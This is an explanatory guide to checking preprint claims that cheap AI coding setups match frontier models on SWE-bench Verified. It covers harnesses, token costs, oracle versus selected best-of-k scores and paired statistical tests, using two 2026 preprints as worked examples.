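# How to check a preprint's claim that a cheap AI setup matches a frontier model on a coding benchmark

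## How a coding-benchmark score and its price are produced

A coding benchmark is a fixed set of programming tasks whose answers are marked automatically. Companies that build language models use these benchmarks to compare their products. The best known, SWE-bench, takes its tasks from bugs and feature requests that people reported in real open-source software. Models differ widely in price. A frontier model, one of the strongest available at a given date, can cost five times as much as a small model from the same company for the same amount of text. Researchers therefore try to match a frontier model's score for less money by running a small model many times or having it query other models, and they often report that they have succeeded.

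Such reports usually come out as preprints, papers that the authors post online before peer review or without it. Much of the field uses the server arXiv, where volunteer moderators with expertise in the subject check that each paper is a research article of interest to its field and is in the right category. They can decline work that lacks substance or contains plagiarism or falsified data. They do not review papers as a journal's referees would or rerun the experiments, so the figures in a preprint are the authors' own claims until someone else checks them. Since 1 October 2026 arXiv has also limited how many papers an author may submit, currently to two a month. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, attributes this temporary limit to a doubling of monthly submissions in two years, to 40,363.

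Two preprints from 2026 serve as worked examples from here on. *Agentic Systems as Boosting Weak Reasoning Models* (Sunkaraneni, Beneventano et al., 2026), later retitled *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* and here called the nano preprint, reports a score of 76.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a 500-task selection from SWE-bench. Its system makes eight attempts at each task with GPT-5.4 nano, a small OpenAI model. The preprint describes this score as matching Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 Thinking. *Matching Frontier Code Agents with Lightweight Models via Multi-Model Consultation* (Ghanta and Paladugu, 2026), here called the Haiku preprint, reports 74.6% on the same tasks for Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, with help from two other models. It compares this with 74.4% for the larger Claude 4.5 Opus and puts the saving at 62% per task.

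The stronger models in these ties were the best of late 2025. In Ghanta and Paladugu's copy of the 15 December 2025 leaderboard, Claude 4.5 Opus ranked first and Gemini 3 Pro second. By May 2026, when the nano preprint appeared, Sunkaraneni and colleagues already plotted GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 at about 82%, well above both. In December 2026 the strongest public models are Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4. Because the strongest models change this quickly, a reader should first check the date of any preprint that calls a model "frontier".

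The typical claim has three parts: a score, a match with a frontier model, and a cost. Each can be wrong or misleading even when the other two are sound. The cheap system may have solved as many tasks as reported, but the match may mean little because the comparison model ran with different tools or because the test has too few tasks to tell the two apart. The score and the match may be sound while the cost figure leaves out some of the calls used to produce the answer. The cost may also be accurate when the score was counted in an unusual way. The abstract of the Haiku preprint makes all three claims. The abstract of the nano preprint's first version claims only a score and a match.

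### One task from start to finish

The task django-11099 is one of the smaller ones in SWE-bench Verified. Django, a Python toolkit for building websites, accepted usernames that ended in a line break because it checked them against a pattern ending in a dollar sign. In Python's pattern language, a dollar sign matches the end of a text and also the spot just before a final line break. The developers replaced it with `\Z`, which matches only the very end. The whole change, which appears in OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), touches two lines of one file.

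On GitHub, the site where Django's developers keep their code, a report like this is called an "issue" and a proposed change that answers it is called a "pull request". Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (*SWE-bench*, 2023) built the benchmark from about 90,000 pull requests in 12 popular Python projects. They kept the accepted ones that resolved an issue and changed the project's tests, which are small programs that check whether the code behaves as it should. Then they ran the tests on the code before and after each change and kept only the changes that made at least one failing test pass, which left 2,294 tasks.

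For each task, the model gets the text of the issue and a copy of the repository (the project's files) as it was before the fix. On average, the issue is 195 words long and the code is 438,000 lines. The model does not see the developers' own fix, called the reference patch, or the tests that came with it.

A language model on its own only turns text into more text. The program that gives it tools, limits its steps and collects its answer is called the harness. Epoch AI, an independent research group, describes a fairly simple one on its page *SWE-bench Verified*. The prompt includes the issue, the available tools, a budget and an instruction not to modify the tests. The model can run commands and view or edit files. It takes one action at a time, seeing the output before taking the next, until it submits or exceeds the budget. All of this runs in a container, a closed-off Linux environment,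 without network access.

On the Django task, the model might search the repository for the username check, open the right file, and try a username ending in a line break, which Django accepts. It would then edit the pattern, check that Django now rejects the username, and submit. The full record of such an attempt is called a trajectory and can run to dozens of steps. The score depends only on the final patch, which lists the lines to remove and the lines to add.

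A program separate from the model scores the patch by applying it to the original code and running the hidden tests, which the system must not see while it works (it may run the older tests already in its copy of the repository). Some of the hidden tests failed before the developers' fix and passed after it. For the Django task, such a test would submit a username ending in a line break and check that it is rejected. Other hidden tests passed both before and after the fix, and they catch a patch that fixes the bug but breaks something else. Jimenez and colleagues report a median of 51 of these per task. The task counts as solved if every test passes, and otherwise it gets no credit. Nobody reads the patch, so a fix can be very different from the developers' and still count, while a correct fix can be rejected because it fails a single test.

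The score is the percentage of tasks solved. On a 500-task benchmark, each solved task adds 0.2 percentage points, so 76.4% means 382 tasks solved and 74.6% means 373.

### Verified, Pro and the leaderboards

The original 2,294 tasks included some that no programmer could fairly have solved from the issue text alone. In 2024, OpenAI had three software engineers review each of 1,699 tasks and, with the benchmark's creators, selected 500 to form SWE-bench Verified. It still covers only the same 12 Python projects, and many of its tasks are small. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da et al., 2025) counts 161 that need a change of just one or two lines, as the Django task does.

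In 2023 the best model, Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the full SWE-bench, and by February 2026 the best score on SWE-bench Verified was 80.9%. The two scores aren't directly comparable because the 2023 models had no tools. They had to write each patch in one attempt, using only files selected by a search program. OpenAI stopped reporting Verified scores in February 2026, citing faulty tests and signs that models had been trained on the solutions.

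It recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, which Deng and colleagues at the data company Scale AI published in September 2025. Pro has 1,865 tasks from 41 repositories, in Python, Go, JavaScript and TypeScript among other languages. Only 731 tasks, from 11 repositories, are public. Another 276 come from private code that Scale AI bought from start-ups, and the company holds back the remaining 858 to test later whether models have overfitted to the public ones. The reference patches average 107 lines across four files, compared with 33 lines and fewer than two files in the original SWE-bench. Larger tasks leave more open to interpretation, so the model also gets a written list of requirements and, where the tests depend on them, the names of the functions it must create.

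Scores on Verified and Pro are not comparable. Claude 4.5 Sonnet scored 70.6% on the December 2025 Verified leaderboard but solved 43.6% of Pro's public tasks in tests by Deng and colleagues. No model in that study reached 20% on the private start-up code. Pro has also aged quickly. Frontier models went from 23.3% to 80.3% on its public tasks in eight months, according to OpenAI's audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. OpenAI judged about 30% of the tasks broken and withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark.

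Several organizations keep leaderboards, and they do not all measure the same thing. The SWE-bench team runs the official leaderboard for Verified, which has two lists. The full list accepts any system, from a simple loop to setups that make several attempts and then review them. The narrower list compares models by running each in the same minimal harness, mini-SWE-agent, which gives the model only a command line. The team warns that even within this list, results from releases 1.x and 2.x of the harness are not necessarily comparable. A preprint can reasonably compare an elaborate system with a model from the narrower list, but readers should know that the model had only the minimal harness.

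Epoch AI runs its own tests on 484 of the 500 Verified tasks, because the other 16 do not run reliably on its machines. For Pro, the non-profit Center for AI Safety (CAIS) publishes results on a dashboard, and its *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes the method. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis has dropped Pro from its rankings. Model developers also publish scores for their own models, sometimes on slightly fewer tasks. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI used 477 of the Verified tasks for GPT-5.

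In February 2026, Epoch AI upgraded its harness, containers and token limits, then retested key models. The same models scored significantly higher. A benchmark score therefore reflects both the model and the harness, and a preprint that names only the model leaves out part of what produced its score.

### Tokens and prices

Providers charge by the token, a piece of text that is often a short word or part of a longer one. They charge more for output, the text that comes out of the model, than for input, the text that goes in. Output normally includes the reasoning that a model writes before it acts, even if the user never sees it. According to the price lists that Ghanta and Paladugu used, Claude Haiku 4.5 cost $1 per million input tokens and $5 per million output tokens in December 2025. Claude 4.5 Opus cost $5 and $25.

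When a model works in a loop, input often costs more in total than output. The model has no memory between calls, so at every step the harness has to resend the whole history: the instructions, the issue, each earlier action, and every file and error message so far.

In an invented but plausible example, the opening prompt has 5,000 tokens, and at each step the model writes 300 tokens and gets 700 tokens of command output back. The first call then has 5,000 tokens of input, the second 6,000 and the third 7,000. After 65 steps, about the average in the Haiku preprint, the inputs add up to 2.4 million tokens and the outputs to 19,500. At Haiku's list prices, the input costs $2.41 and the output 10 cents, although the trajectory contains only 70,000 tokens of distinct text. Doubling the number of steps would double the output and nearly quadruple the input. Epoch AI also describes token use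 as growing quadratically, and for this reason it allows each task up to 20 million tokens of repeated input.

Providers reduce this cost by storing the part of the history they have already processed and charging less for it when it is sent again. The stored text is called cached tokens. According to Ghanta and Paladugu, Anthropic charges a tenth of the normal input price for cached tokens, and somewhat more than the normal price to store the text initially. Since most of an agent's input is repeated text, the discount can largely determine the bill, and two teams that run the same agent on the same tasks may pay quite different amounts.

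The figure to look for in a preprint is the cost per task, which is the price of all the model calls made for a task, whether or not the system solved it. If the system makes eight attempts, the cost includes all eight trajectories, each with its own growing history, and the calls that choose among the eight patches.

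## One attempt, several attempts, and the best attempt chosen afterwards

A system that attempts a task eight times produces eight patches, which often differ because language models generate text partly at random. Some may pass the hidden tests while others fail. Researchers can score the same patches in three ways, and the scores can differ by more than ten percentage points. Only 5.4 points separated first place from fifth on the December 2025 leaderboard.

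### Three scores from the same attempts

Pass@1 is the share of tasks that a system solves with one attempt each. An attempt is one trajectory that ends in one patch. During an attempt, the agent may test its work, undo edits or call another model for advice. If researchers run the whole benchmark several times, pass@1 is the average score across the runs.

Oracle best-of-k is the share of tasks for which at least one of k attempts passes the hidden tests. The "oracle" is an imaginary judge who always picks a correct patch if there is one.

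Selected best-of-k is the share of tasks solved when a system picks one of the k attempts without seeing the hidden tests. The score usually falls between pass@1, which is the average result of picking at random, and the oracle figure, which is the result of perfect picking. A bad selector can do worse than random picking.

The oracle figure follows from the chance q that a single attempt solves a given task. If the attempts are independent, all k of them fail with probability (1 − q)^k, so at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − q)^k. The benchmark score is the average of this over all N tasks:

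oracle best-of-k = (1/N) × Σ [1 − (1 − q)^k]

Here is an invented benchmark of four tasks with very different values of q:

| Task | One attempt (q) | Any of two | Any of eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| B | 50% | 75% | 99.6% |
| C | 10% | 19% | 57.0% |
| D | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 40% | 48.5% | 64.1% |

The formula has to come before the averaging, with a separate calculation for each task. Putting the average q of 40% into the formula would give 64% for two attempts and 98% for eight, which is far too high. Extra attempts help only on tasks the model solves some of the time, not on task A, which it always solves, or task D, which it never solves. Because of task D, the model's score here cannot exceed 75%, however many attempts it makes. Sunkaraneni and colleagues call cases like task D blind spots, and no method of choosing among patches can solve them.

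Researchers don't know q in practice, so they estimate the score from repeated runs. Suppose a model solves a task in three of ten runs. There are 45 ways to pick two of those runs, and 24 of them include at least one success, so the task adds 24/45, or 53%, of a solved task to the oracle best-of-2 score. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran three open-weight models on SWE-bench Verified in several configurations, ten times each. By this method, Devstral-2, a coding model from the French company Mistral, solved 63.5% of tasks with one attempt, 76.2% when at least one of five attempts had to succeed, and 49.1% when all five had to succeed.

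Papers use different names for these scores. *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (2026) calls the selected score "Best@K", the upper bound "Oracle Pass@K" and the score for a random pick "Random@K". Other labels are easier to misread. *CWM* (2025), a report on an open-weight coding model, gives "pass@1" rates of 53.9% without "test-time scaling" and 65.8% with it. For the higher figure, the system generates several candidate patches and 40 tests of its own for each task, then picks one patch to submit. Under the definitions here, that makes 65.8% a selected best-of-k score. Whatever the label, a reader needs to find out how many patches the system produced per task and what information it had when it chose among them.

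### The Haiku preprint: 66.6% or 74.6%

Ghanta and Paladugu ran Claude Haiku 4.5 on all 500 tasks in two setups. In the plain setup, Haiku worked alone with up to 250 steps per task and solved 323 tasks (64.6%).

In the second setup, Haiku could also consult OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Codex and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview. The triggers included several valid approaches, an unfamiliar programming interface and at least two failures. Both advisers received the issue, Haiku's current plan and a specific question. A server merged their answers, and Haiku decided what to do with them. Haiku consulted them 655 times, about 1.3 times per task, and solved 333 tasks, or 66.6%. The advisers were not all small models, since GPT-5.2 with high reasoning ranked third on the December 2025 leaderboard, at 71.8%.

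Both figures are pass@1, because each run submitted one patch per task. Using a second model does not change that. The SWE-bench team had its minimal harness switch at random between GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 at every step, and the mixture solved 39 of 50 tasks, compared with 32 and 33 for the models alone. In a follow-up on all 500 tasks, the two models took turns and solved 333, again more than either did alone. The gain came from single attempts, but it was unusual, since most of the team's other mixtures scored no better than the stronger of their models.

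The 74.6% in the Haiku preprint counts a task as solved if Haiku solved it in either of two runs, one plain and one with consultation. Haiku solved 283 tasks in both runs, 40 only in the plain run, and 50 only in the run with consultation, for a total of 373 of the 500 tasks. It solved the other 127 in neither run.

To choose between the two patches for a task, Ghanta and Paladugu ran the official SWE-bench tests on the plain patch and kept it if it passed. Otherwise they tested the patch from the consultation run and kept that if it passed. If both failed, the task counted as unsolved. Because they chose the patch using the same hidden tests that determine the score, 74.6% is an oracle best-of-2 figure.

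Ghanta and Paladugu are partly open about this. In their results tables, they label the number "Resolve@2 (oracle)" and add that it is an upper bound, not the result of a single policy. In the methods section, they argue that the procedure is "not an oracle with access to ground truth" because it relies only on test outcomes. The procedure never looks at the reference patch, but the test outcomes already show which patches will count as correct. The title and conclusion omit the qualification, and the conclusion presents 74.6% as what the system achieves and as a match for Claude 4.5 Opus.

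A developer with an open bug could not use the hidden tests to choose between the two patches, because those tests came with the developers' own fix and usually do not exist while the bug is open. A usable version of the system would need another way to choose, which would matter only for the 90 tasks on which the runs disagreed. Tossing a coin would get about half of them right, for a total of 328 tasks, or 65.6%. Claude 4.5 Opus solved 372, so a selector would have to choose correctly on 89 of the 90 to match it. Ghanta and Paladugu suggest two options for real use, consulting only when the agent is uncertain or trying the plain agent first, but they present these as recommendations, not results.

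On single attempts, the comparison is 66.6% for Haiku with consultation against 74.4% for Opus, a difference of 39 tasks.

### The missing control

Consultation alone raised Haiku's score by two points. The other eight points came from counting a task as solved if either run solved it. Some of that gain would have appeared without consultation, because a second attempt by the same model also solves some tasks the first one missed.

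Running the plain agent twice and counting the tasks that either run solves would show how much of the combined score comes from having a second attempt. If two plain runs also reached about 74%, the advisers would have added almost nothing to that score. If two plain runs reached only 68%, most of the remaining difference could be due to the advice. Ghanta and Paladugu did not run this control. Their limitations section calls this the most significant gap in their method and says they cannot definitively claim that several models do better than repeated runs of one. Their conclusion nevertheless credits model diversity with value "beyond stochastic retries".

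Ghanta and Paladugu left it out because they ran the plain agent at temperature 0. Temperature controls how randomly the model chooses each token. At 0 it always takes the most likely token, so in theory a second run would repeat the first exactly. But they concede elsewhere in the preprint that the model's behavior may still vary slightly.

Bjarnason and colleagues found that runs at temperature 0 can vary considerably. Rounding in parallel calculations and the way a server groups requests can change which token ranks highest, and one different token is enough to change what an agent does next. On one Django task, two runs of the model Qwen3-32B at temperature 0 produced the same first 93 tokens, then one continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first run searched a single file and put its change in the wrong place. The second searched the whole directory and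 solved the task. Across all their configurations, the largest gain from allowing five attempts, 24.9 points, occurred at temperature 0. They did not test Haiku, so the size of its variation is unknown, but a second run would probably have differed from the first.

The formula gives only a wide range for the missing result. If Haiku had the same 64.6% chance on every task, two attempts would reach 87.5%. Ghanta and Paladugu calculate this figure and rightly treat it as an upper bound, since real tasks differ in difficulty. The result would stay at 64.6% if Haiku always solved some tasks and never solved the rest. The reported 74.6% lies between the two, so it could be better or worse than two plain runs.

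Results for other models suggest that retries alone can raise scores a lot. Devstral-2 started at 63.5%, close to plain Haiku, and gained 12.7 points from five attempts without help from any other model. Each further attempt adds less than the one before, so the second must account for at least a quarter of that gain, or about three points. On GSM-Plus, a set of mathematics word problems, Sunkaraneni and colleagues report that a small Qwen model went from 49.1% with one attempt to 63.6% when either of two attempts could count. Neither case shows what Haiku would do on SWE-bench, but in both the second attempt added no complexity.

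Ghanta and Paladugu also report that both of their runs solved 76% of the tasks that at least one of them solved. The rest split 40 to 50 between the runs, which is too even to show that either setup is better. They take this as evidence that the setups complement each other. However, two runs of the same plain agent would also disagree on some tasks, about equally often in each direction, so an even split cannot replace the control.

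### The nano preprint: choosing without the hidden tests

Both preprints cite *Large Language Monkeys*, a 2024 paper by Bradley Brown and colleagues that studied how many more problems a model solves when it makes repeated attempts. The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab later released CodeMonkeys, a system that also selects one of its attempts. It scored 57.4% on SWE-bench Verified with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When the lab applied the same selection method to patches from other teams' top submissions, it reached 66.2%, more than the best of those submissions alone. The Haiku preprint lacks this kind of choice between patches from different systems.

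Sunkaraneni and colleagues built a system that chooses one patch from several attempts. They ran nano eight times independently on each task in mini-SWE-agent and stored the patches before testing any selection method. A single nano run solved 335 tasks, or 67.0%. At least one of the eight patches was correct for 395 tasks, so an oracle that always picked a correct patch when one existed would score 79.0% (the oracle best-of-8). The headline figure of 76.4% is the score with their selection method. They report all three numbers and state that nobody could deploy the oracle.

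The selection has three steps, and nano itself does the judging.

1. Critics look at one patch at a time. A critic is a separate call to the model that receives the issue and a patch and answers yes or no: does this patch fix the problem without breaking anything? Each patch gets five such votes. In the best-scoring version, the system drops patches that received no yes votes at all. If that would remove every patch, it falls back on the critics' ranking.

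2. Comparators look at the remaining patches in pairs. The model has to state in one sentence what is probably wrong, list what each patch changes, and check whether each change would fix the fault or affect unrelated behavior. Then it names a winner or declares a tie. The instructions tell it to prefer the smaller fix and not to reward visible effort. Because a model may favor whichever patch it reads first, the system also asks with the order reversed. A patch wins the pair only if the model prefers it both ways, and anything else is a tie.

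3. Copeland scoring, a rule from voting theory, turns these results into a ranking. A patch gets one point for each pair it wins and nothing for a tie or a loss. The system submits the patch with the most points. If several have the same number, it takes the one with the lowest number in the stored list.

Suppose the critics give patch 1 four yes votes, patch 2 none, patch 3 three and patch 4 five. Patch 2 drops out. Patches 1 and 4 each beat patch 3 in both orders and get a point. When the model compares patches 1 and 4, it picks whichever is shown first, so neither scores. The system breaks the tie by submitting patch 1, which comes earlier in the list. If patch 1 fails the hidden tests, the task counts as unsolved even if patch 4 would have passed.

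This score is legitimate because the selector could choose wrongly. The critics and comparators work from the issue text and the patches, which a developer with an open bug would also have. Sunkaraneni and colleagues withheld the hidden-test results from the selector and used them only afterwards, to score its choices and calculate the oracle figure. However, 76.4% is the best result from six critic settings they compared on the same 500 tasks. The lowest-scoring setting still reached 75.8%.

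Sunkaraneni and colleagues judge the selector separately from the model by measuring how much of the possible gain it achieved. One attempt scores 67.0%, and a perfect choice among eight would score 79.0%, a gain of 12.0 points. The selector scored 76.4%, a gain of 9.4 points, which is 78.3% of the possible gain. In tasks, that is 47 out of a possible 60.

However, the 67.0% comes from a separate run. The eight stored attempts average 68.4%, which is what a random choice among them would score on average. From that baseline, the selector gained 8.0 of a possible 10.6 points, or about 75%. This is a better measure of the selector because it compares different choices from the same set of patches.

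Of the 118 tasks that the system failed, only 13 had a correct patch among nano's eight attempts, so a better selector could add at most 13 solved tasks.

Most of the improvement comes from the comparators. Without the critics, the system still scores 75.8%. Using a knockout tournament instead of comparing every pair lowers that to 74.6%. Collecting more votes on each pair hardly helps. In a separate analysis without critics, one vote per pair gave 75.5% and fifteen gave 75.9%.

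### Weaker results with other models

Sunkaraneni and colleagues also tried selection on patches from three open-weight models. To treat all four sets of patches alike, they left out the critics and used three comparator votes per pair, so the nano figure here is slightly below the headline score. As a simple control, they picked the patch whose text most resembled the others, which doesn't require a model to judge the patches.

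| Model making the attempts | One attempt (average) | Most similar patch | Comparators' choice | Oracle best-of-8 | Share of gain recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 68.4% | 70.0% | 75.7% | 79.0% | 69% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 66.4% | 67.4% | 72.3% | 79.2% | 46% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 53.8% | 57.4% | 67.1% | 76.6% | 58% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 56.0% | 62.6% | 61.0% | 74.8% | 27% |

The oracle scores are fairly close together, but the selected scores differ more. Qwen3.6-27B has a slightly higher oracle score than nano but scores 3.4 points lower after selection. A preprint that reported only oracle scores would make these two models look about equally good.

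For Gemma, the comparators did worse than several simple rules. Taking the first patch scored 61.8%, and taking the shortest scored 62.8%. Neither rule is reliable, though. The shortest patch was correct only 29.4% of the time for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, far below a random choice. On the other three sets, the comparators beat every simple rule. These controls take little compute once the patches exist, and a preprint that proposes an elaborate selector should include them.

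Selection can fail when a model judges its own patches poorly, as Qwen3.6-27B did. It approved 94% of the correct patches but rejected only 4% of the wrong ones, so its approval was very weak evidence that a patch was correct. When it compared patches and named a winner, it was right 56% of the time, not much better than chance. With access to the repository, this figure rose to 63%, and the recovered share of the gain rose from 24% to 40%.

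The choice of selector matters just as much in other work. *SWE-World* (2026) compares three trained selectors on attempts from a single model that solves 55.0% of SWE-bench Verified in one attempt. With eight attempts, the paper's own selector reached 68.2%, while two earlier ones reached 59.4% and 59.6%. Selection can even lower the success rate, as Sunkaraneni and colleagues' full system did, from 80.5% to 73.0%, on CommonGen, where a model has to write text that includes required concepts. A good result with one model and one kind of task is therefore weak evidence that the same selector will work elsewhere.

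### The same number of attempts for the comparison model

The nano preprint compares the score from eight attempts and a round of judging with the standalone scores of Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 Thinking. The match supports the claim that a system built on nano can solve as many of these tasks as a stronger model does on its own. It does not show that the two models are equally capable, because the stronger model could make several attempts too.

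Strong models also benefit from more attempts. *SWE-Nexus* (2026) gives results for 12 model variants on a separate benchmark of 600 software tasks. With four attempts instead of one, Claude Opus 4.8 rose from 37.8% to 45.0%, GPT-5.5 from 33.7% to 40.3%, and the weaker DeepSeek-V4-Flash from 21.0% to 28.3%. All three gained about seven points, so the gaps between them barely changed. These figures assume that the best attempt is always chosen, and a real selector would achieve only part of the gain.

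Claude 4.5 Opus, one of the models that the cheap systems are supposed to match, has also been tested with several attempts. Its score on SWE-bench Verified, in mini-SWE-agent, rose from 70.9% to 77.6% with a method that compares several attempts and gives summaries of earlier attempts to new ones. That is higher than the nano system's 76.4%, although the methods differ and the scores are close.

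A preprint can make the comparison fair by giving the frontier model the same number of attempts and the same selector. Otherwise, the match is between several attempts by the cheap setup and one by the frontier model. That result can still help someone who wants the cheapest way to reach a given score, provided the cost covers all the attempts.

The figure comparable to the Haiku preprint's 74.6% would be the share of tasks that Claude 4.5 Opus solves in at least one of two runs. Opus solved 372 tasks in a single run, and the two Haiku runs combined solved 373. Opus would move ahead if a second run solved two of the tasks that the first one missed.

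## How much a tie between two scores shows

Sunkaraneni and colleagues report 76.4% for nano with eight attempts and selection, and they quote the same score for Claude Opus 4.5 Thinking. This tie could mean that the two systems are equally good at fixing bugs, or only that 500 tasks are too few to reveal the difference between them. To judge a tie, a reader needs to know how large a difference the test could have missed.

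### The margin of error on 500 tasks

A benchmark's tasks stand in for all the similar bugs that developers might want fixed. On a different 500 of the same kind, the same system would get a somewhat different score. The standard error gives the typical size of this variation. For a score p on n tasks, it is:

standard error = √(p × (1 − p) / n)

For a score of 76.4% on 500 tasks, the standard error is √(0.764 × 0.236 / 500) = 0.019, or 1.9 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of the score, from 72.7% to 80.1%. If researchers repeated the test many times with fresh tasks and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the system's true success rate.

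A difference between two scores is less certain than either score, because both can be off. If the errors are independent, the standard error of the difference is √(1.9² + 1.9²) = 2.7 points, and the 95% interval extends 5.3 points either way. The nano system could then be five points worse or better than Claude Opus 4.5 Thinking and still tie with it.

The margins for scores near 76.4% shrink slowly as the number of tasks grows:

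| Tasks | One score | Difference between two scores |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | ± 8.3 points | ± 11.8 points |
| 500 (Verified) | ± 3.7 points | ± 5.3 points |
| 731 (public part of Pro) | ± 3.1 points | ± 4.4 points |
| 2,294 (full SWE-bench) | ± 1.7 points | ± 2.5 points |

Some differences are large enough to show up on 500 tasks. In single attempts, Haiku with consultation scored 66.6% and Claude 4.5 Opus scored 74.4%. The 7.8-point gap has a margin of error of 5.6 points, so Opus was ahead by between 2 and 13 points.

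The same method doesn't work for comparing Haiku's 66.6% with the combined 74.6%. The combined figure counts every task solved in the consultation run plus 40 more, so it could not have been lower. Ghanta and Paladugu nevertheless compare the two confidence intervals and note that they barely touch.

### Comparing task by task

When two systems attempt the same tasks, treating their scores as independent overstates the uncertainty in the difference between them. On most tasks, both systems succeed or both fail, and these tasks don't show which system is better. A paired comparison uses only the tasks that one system solved and the other did not.

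The usual method is McNemar's test. If two systems are equally good, each task that only one of them solved is like a coin toss, so these tasks should split about evenly between the two. Let b be the number of tasks that only the first system solved and c the number that only the second solved. The test divides c − b by √(b + c), which is the typical size of a difference due to chance.

Plain Haiku solved 40 tasks that Haiku with consultation missed, and Haiku with consultation solved 50 that plain Haiku missed. Dividing the difference by the square root of the total gives 10 / √90 = 1.05. If consultation made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur 29% of the time, which is what Ghanta and Paladugu's p = 0.29 means. An exact coin-toss calculation gives about 34%. Researchers conventionally look for a p-value below 0.05. With 90 disagreements, that requires a split of at least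 55 to 35, or a gain of four points.

The same counts give a confidence interval for the gain:

standard error = √(b + c − (c − b)² / n) / n = √(90 − 0.2) / 500 = 1.9 points

The gain is 2.0 points, with an interval from −1.7 to +5.7. Treating the runs as independent would widen the interval to between −3.9 and +7.9. Even the narrower interval includes both a sizable benefit from consultation and slight harm, so the high p-value is not evidence that the two setups are equally good.

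Ghanta and Paladugu's breakdown by repository adds up to 442 tasks instead of 500. In it, one setup alone solved 21 tasks and the other alone solved 33, instead of 40 and 50. Ghanta and Paladugu do not explain the discrepancy. The smaller counts give p = 0.10, so the conclusion would be the same.

*Coding Agents Have Converged* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) gives a formula for how many times larger a benchmark must be to separate two systems. The multiplier is 1.96² × (b + c) / (c − b)². For the two Haiku runs it is about 3.5, which means roughly 1,700 tasks of the same kind. Even with that many tasks, a real two-point gain would pass the test only about half the time.

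A paired test of the nano system against a frontier model requires per-task results for both. The SWE-bench team publishes these results for submissions on its Verified leaderboard, so authors who compare their system with one of those submissions need only release their own list of solved tasks. Liu and colleagues used the published results to compare 134 submissions without running any model. McNemar's test showed no significant difference between any of the 29 neighboring pairs in the top thirty, or between submissions five places apart. Neighbors typically differed by one task in total score but had different results on 61 tasks. For two tied systems with different results on 61 tasks, the margin of error on the difference between their scores is about 3.1 percentage points either way, compared with 5.3 without pairing.

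The test does detect large differences. On the full 2,294-task SWE-bench, where scores ranged from 0.2% to 52.6%, it separated 14 of 23 neighboring pairs. Liu and colleagues suggest dividing the Verified top thirty into three broad groups by tasks solved: 382 to 396, 362 to 378, and 352 to 359. By score alone, the nano system's 382 would put it at the bottom of the first group, while Haiku's combined 373 and Opus's 372 would both fall in the second. The groups are descriptive, and two systems in the same group can still differ in ability.

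Submissions that use the same model can also have very different scores. Liu and colleagues found Claude 3.5 Sonnet in nine harnesses, where it solved between 168 and 317 tasks. Different teams built them, so factors other than the harness may have varied too. Still, a tie with one submission that uses a frontier model is weak evidence that the cheap setup would match that model in a better harness.

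### What "equally good" requires

To show that two systems are equally good, researchers first have to decide how large a difference would matter in practice. They should choose this margin before seeing the results. The standard method is then an equivalence test made of two one-sided tests, one for each direction. The systems pass if the 90% confidence interval for their difference lies entirely within the margin.

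*TruthInsightBench* (2026), a benchmark for scientific discovery, compared four coding agents that scored between 58.4 and 60.3 out of 100. Two agents counted as tied if the interval for the difference between their scores stayed within a margin of four points, set in advance. The widest of the six pairwise intervals ran from −0.06 to +3.79, so all six pairs counted as tied. With a margin of three points, only three pairs would have.

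The two Haiku runs would fail this test with a four-point margin, because the 90% interval for their difference extends from −1.1 to +5.1 points. The data establish neither a difference nor equivalence.

The evidence for a match is stronger for the top two submissions in Liu and colleagues' data. Each solved 396 tasks. Both solved 378 of these, so each solved 18 that the other missed. Because they disagreed on only 36 tasks, the 90% interval for the difference in their scores extends just under two points either side of zero. A reader could reasonably call the two equivalent to within two points on tasks like these.

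Without per-task results, the 90% interval for the nano tie extends 4.4 points either way. The tie would pass an equivalence test only if the margin were wide enough to also count the top four models on the December 2025 leaderboard as equally good.

A margin can also keep readers from making too much of a small lead. Huang (2026), in *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?*, called one submission better than another only if the gap was at least two points and its interval excluded zero. Huang also gave each of the 12 repositories equal weight, because Django supplies nearly half the tasks in Verified. Of the 45 possible pairs in the top ten, 39 had no clear winner. After a correction for making 45 comparisons at once, no pair had one. The submission with the highest equal-weight score was not one of the two that tied for first on the ordinary score, so two systems that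 tie on this mix of projects may not tie on another.

### The same system, run again

A system that repeats the same tasks will usually get a different score. Bjarnason and colleagues ran each configuration ten times, and the best and worst scores for a configuration were between 2.2 and 6.0 points apart. The standard deviation, which measures the typical distance from the average, ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5. They note that a 2026 paper by Ethan Shen and colleagues found a median standard deviation of 1.2 points on the same benchmark.

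With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, single runs of two equally good systems can easily differ by four points. Bjarnason and colleagues calculated how many runs of each system researchers would need for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference:

| True difference | Runs of each system |
|---|---|
| 5 points | 2 |
| 2 points | 9 |
| 1 point | 36 |

By the same formula, confirming the 0.2-point lead of Haiku's combined 74.6% over Opus's 74.4% would take nearly 900 runs of each.

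The standard error of 1.9 points includes this kind of luck, provided that luck on one task is unrelated to luck on another. Repeating the runs reduces only the uncertainty that comes from this luck. Devstral-2, for example, averaged 63.5% with a standard deviation of 1.1 points between runs. The standard error of a single run is about 2.2 points, and averaging more runs can't bring it below about 1.9. Repeated runs can show which system does better on these 500 tasks, but predicting which will do better on other bugs requires more tasks.

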